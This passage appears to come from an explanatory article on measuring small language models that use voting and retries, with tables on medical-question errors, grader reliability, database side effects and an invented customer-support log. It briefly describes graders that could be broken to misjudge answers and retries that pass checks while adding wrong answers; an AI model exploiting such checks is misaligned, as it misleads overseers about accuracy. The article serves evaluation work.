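| Information in the prompt | Accuracy: greedy | Accuracy: vote | High-risk errors: greedy | High-risk errors: vote | Dangerously overconfident: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| Retrieved reference text | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% | 4.8% |
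| Expert explanation plus a distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Voting changed very little. When the prompt contained only the question, nearly all samples agreed on about three quarters of the high-risk errors that remained after voting. As with other repeated errors, neither more votes nor an agreement threshold would catch them.

Better information helped far more. Across all 34 models, a short explanation written by the radiologist cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. This is an upper limit, because the radiologist knew the correct answer when writing it. Realistic retrieval had mixed effects. Compared with a simple search, gathering evidence in several steps raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but it also raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%, which a hospital tracking only accuracy would have missed.

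The scoring rules also show how retries could do harm. Wind and colleagues count an unusable reply as incorrect but never as high-risk, because the model has not chosen an option. If a developer retried such replies until they contained a valid letter, accuracy could not fall, but the number of high-risk errors could rise.

The rates are specific to this test. A second radiologist agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels, mostly because one of them had a lower threshold for calling an option high-risk. The voting experiment included some very large models, so a panel of small models would probably have made more errors of every kind.

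### Are hidden retries harmless if the check is sound?

A program that checks formal proofs accepts only valid ones, so a proof found on the hundredth attempt is as correct as one found on the first. A user who cares only about correctness can ignore the 99 failed attempts.

The attempts are still worth logging. If an update lowers the model's success rate from 50% to 5%, the average number of attempts per proof rises from 2 to 20. The proofs remain valid, so the decline shows up only in the running cost and the waiting time.

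Few checks are this sound, and even a proof checker checks only the formal statement it is given. If the small model also translated the user's question into that statement, it may have proved something the user didn't ask. Ordinary graders also have bugs. Wan and colleagues required each of their graders to fail a run that did nothing, pass a reference solution, and fail a run with corrupted evidence. A reviewer then tried to break the finished grader and found six ways to make it misjudge an answer. All six were due to programming mistakes, which Wan and colleagues fixed.

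Even a reliable check on the last attempt does not undo changes made by earlier ones. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 43% of failed runs left an unintended extra change in the database, such as a duplicate record. The benchmark restores the database before every attempt, but a live system that retries without doing so would keep the duplicate, even if the final attempt was otherwise correct.

### What to measure

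A developer needs to record every attempt, including the rejected ones, along with its request number, its cost and the reason for any rejection. Wind and colleagues set a good example by storing the raw replies, unusable responses, vote counts and response times.

In an invented log of 1,000 customer questions, a small model gets up to three attempts at each. Code checks the format and length, and a judge model checks relevance. If all three attempts fail, the question goes to a member of staff.

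The log alone can't show how many accepted answers are wrong, so someone who doesn't see the judge's verdicts labels 100 random answers accepted on the first attempt, 100 accepted on the second, and all 80 accepted on the third. The labelling needs care because *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) argues that label errors can hide unreliable behaviour. Scaling the results up to the whole log gives the following estimates.

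| Attempt | Made | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 600 | 540 | 60 | 10% |
| Second | 400 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| Third | 200 | 80 | 48 | 32 | 40% |
| Total | 1,600 | 880 | 748 | 132 | 15% |

Six measures then describe the system.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy (right and accepted) | 54% |
| Rejection rate by cause | 45% of attempts: 330 malformed, 160 off topic, 110 refusals, 90 too long, 30 timeouts |
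| Attempts per returned answer | 1.8 |
| Error rate of accepted answers | 15% |
| Abstention rate | 12% |
| Total cost | 1,860 units, or 2.5 per right answer |

(One attempt costs one unit. The judge reads the 1,040 attempts that pass the other checks, at a quarter of a unit each.)

A dashboard that counted only valid replies would show that retries raised the success rate from 60% to 88%. The labels show that right answers rose from 54% to 74.8% of requests, and wrong answers from 6% to 13.2%. The third attempt added 48 right answers and 32 wrong ones. Even ignoring the computation it uses, that attempt is worth making only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

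The estimates are uncertain. Ten errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true error rate of about 6% to 17%. The developer should also label some of the rejected attempts to estimate how many were good.

The right repair depends on why an output was rejected. Malformed output is the largest group, and constrained decoding might prevent most of it without a retry. Refused questions could go straight to staff instead of being retried. Suppose the model declined 40 questions on its first attempt, and retries produced 25 answers, 15 of them wrong. Skipping those retries would lose 10 right answers and prevent 15 wrong ones.
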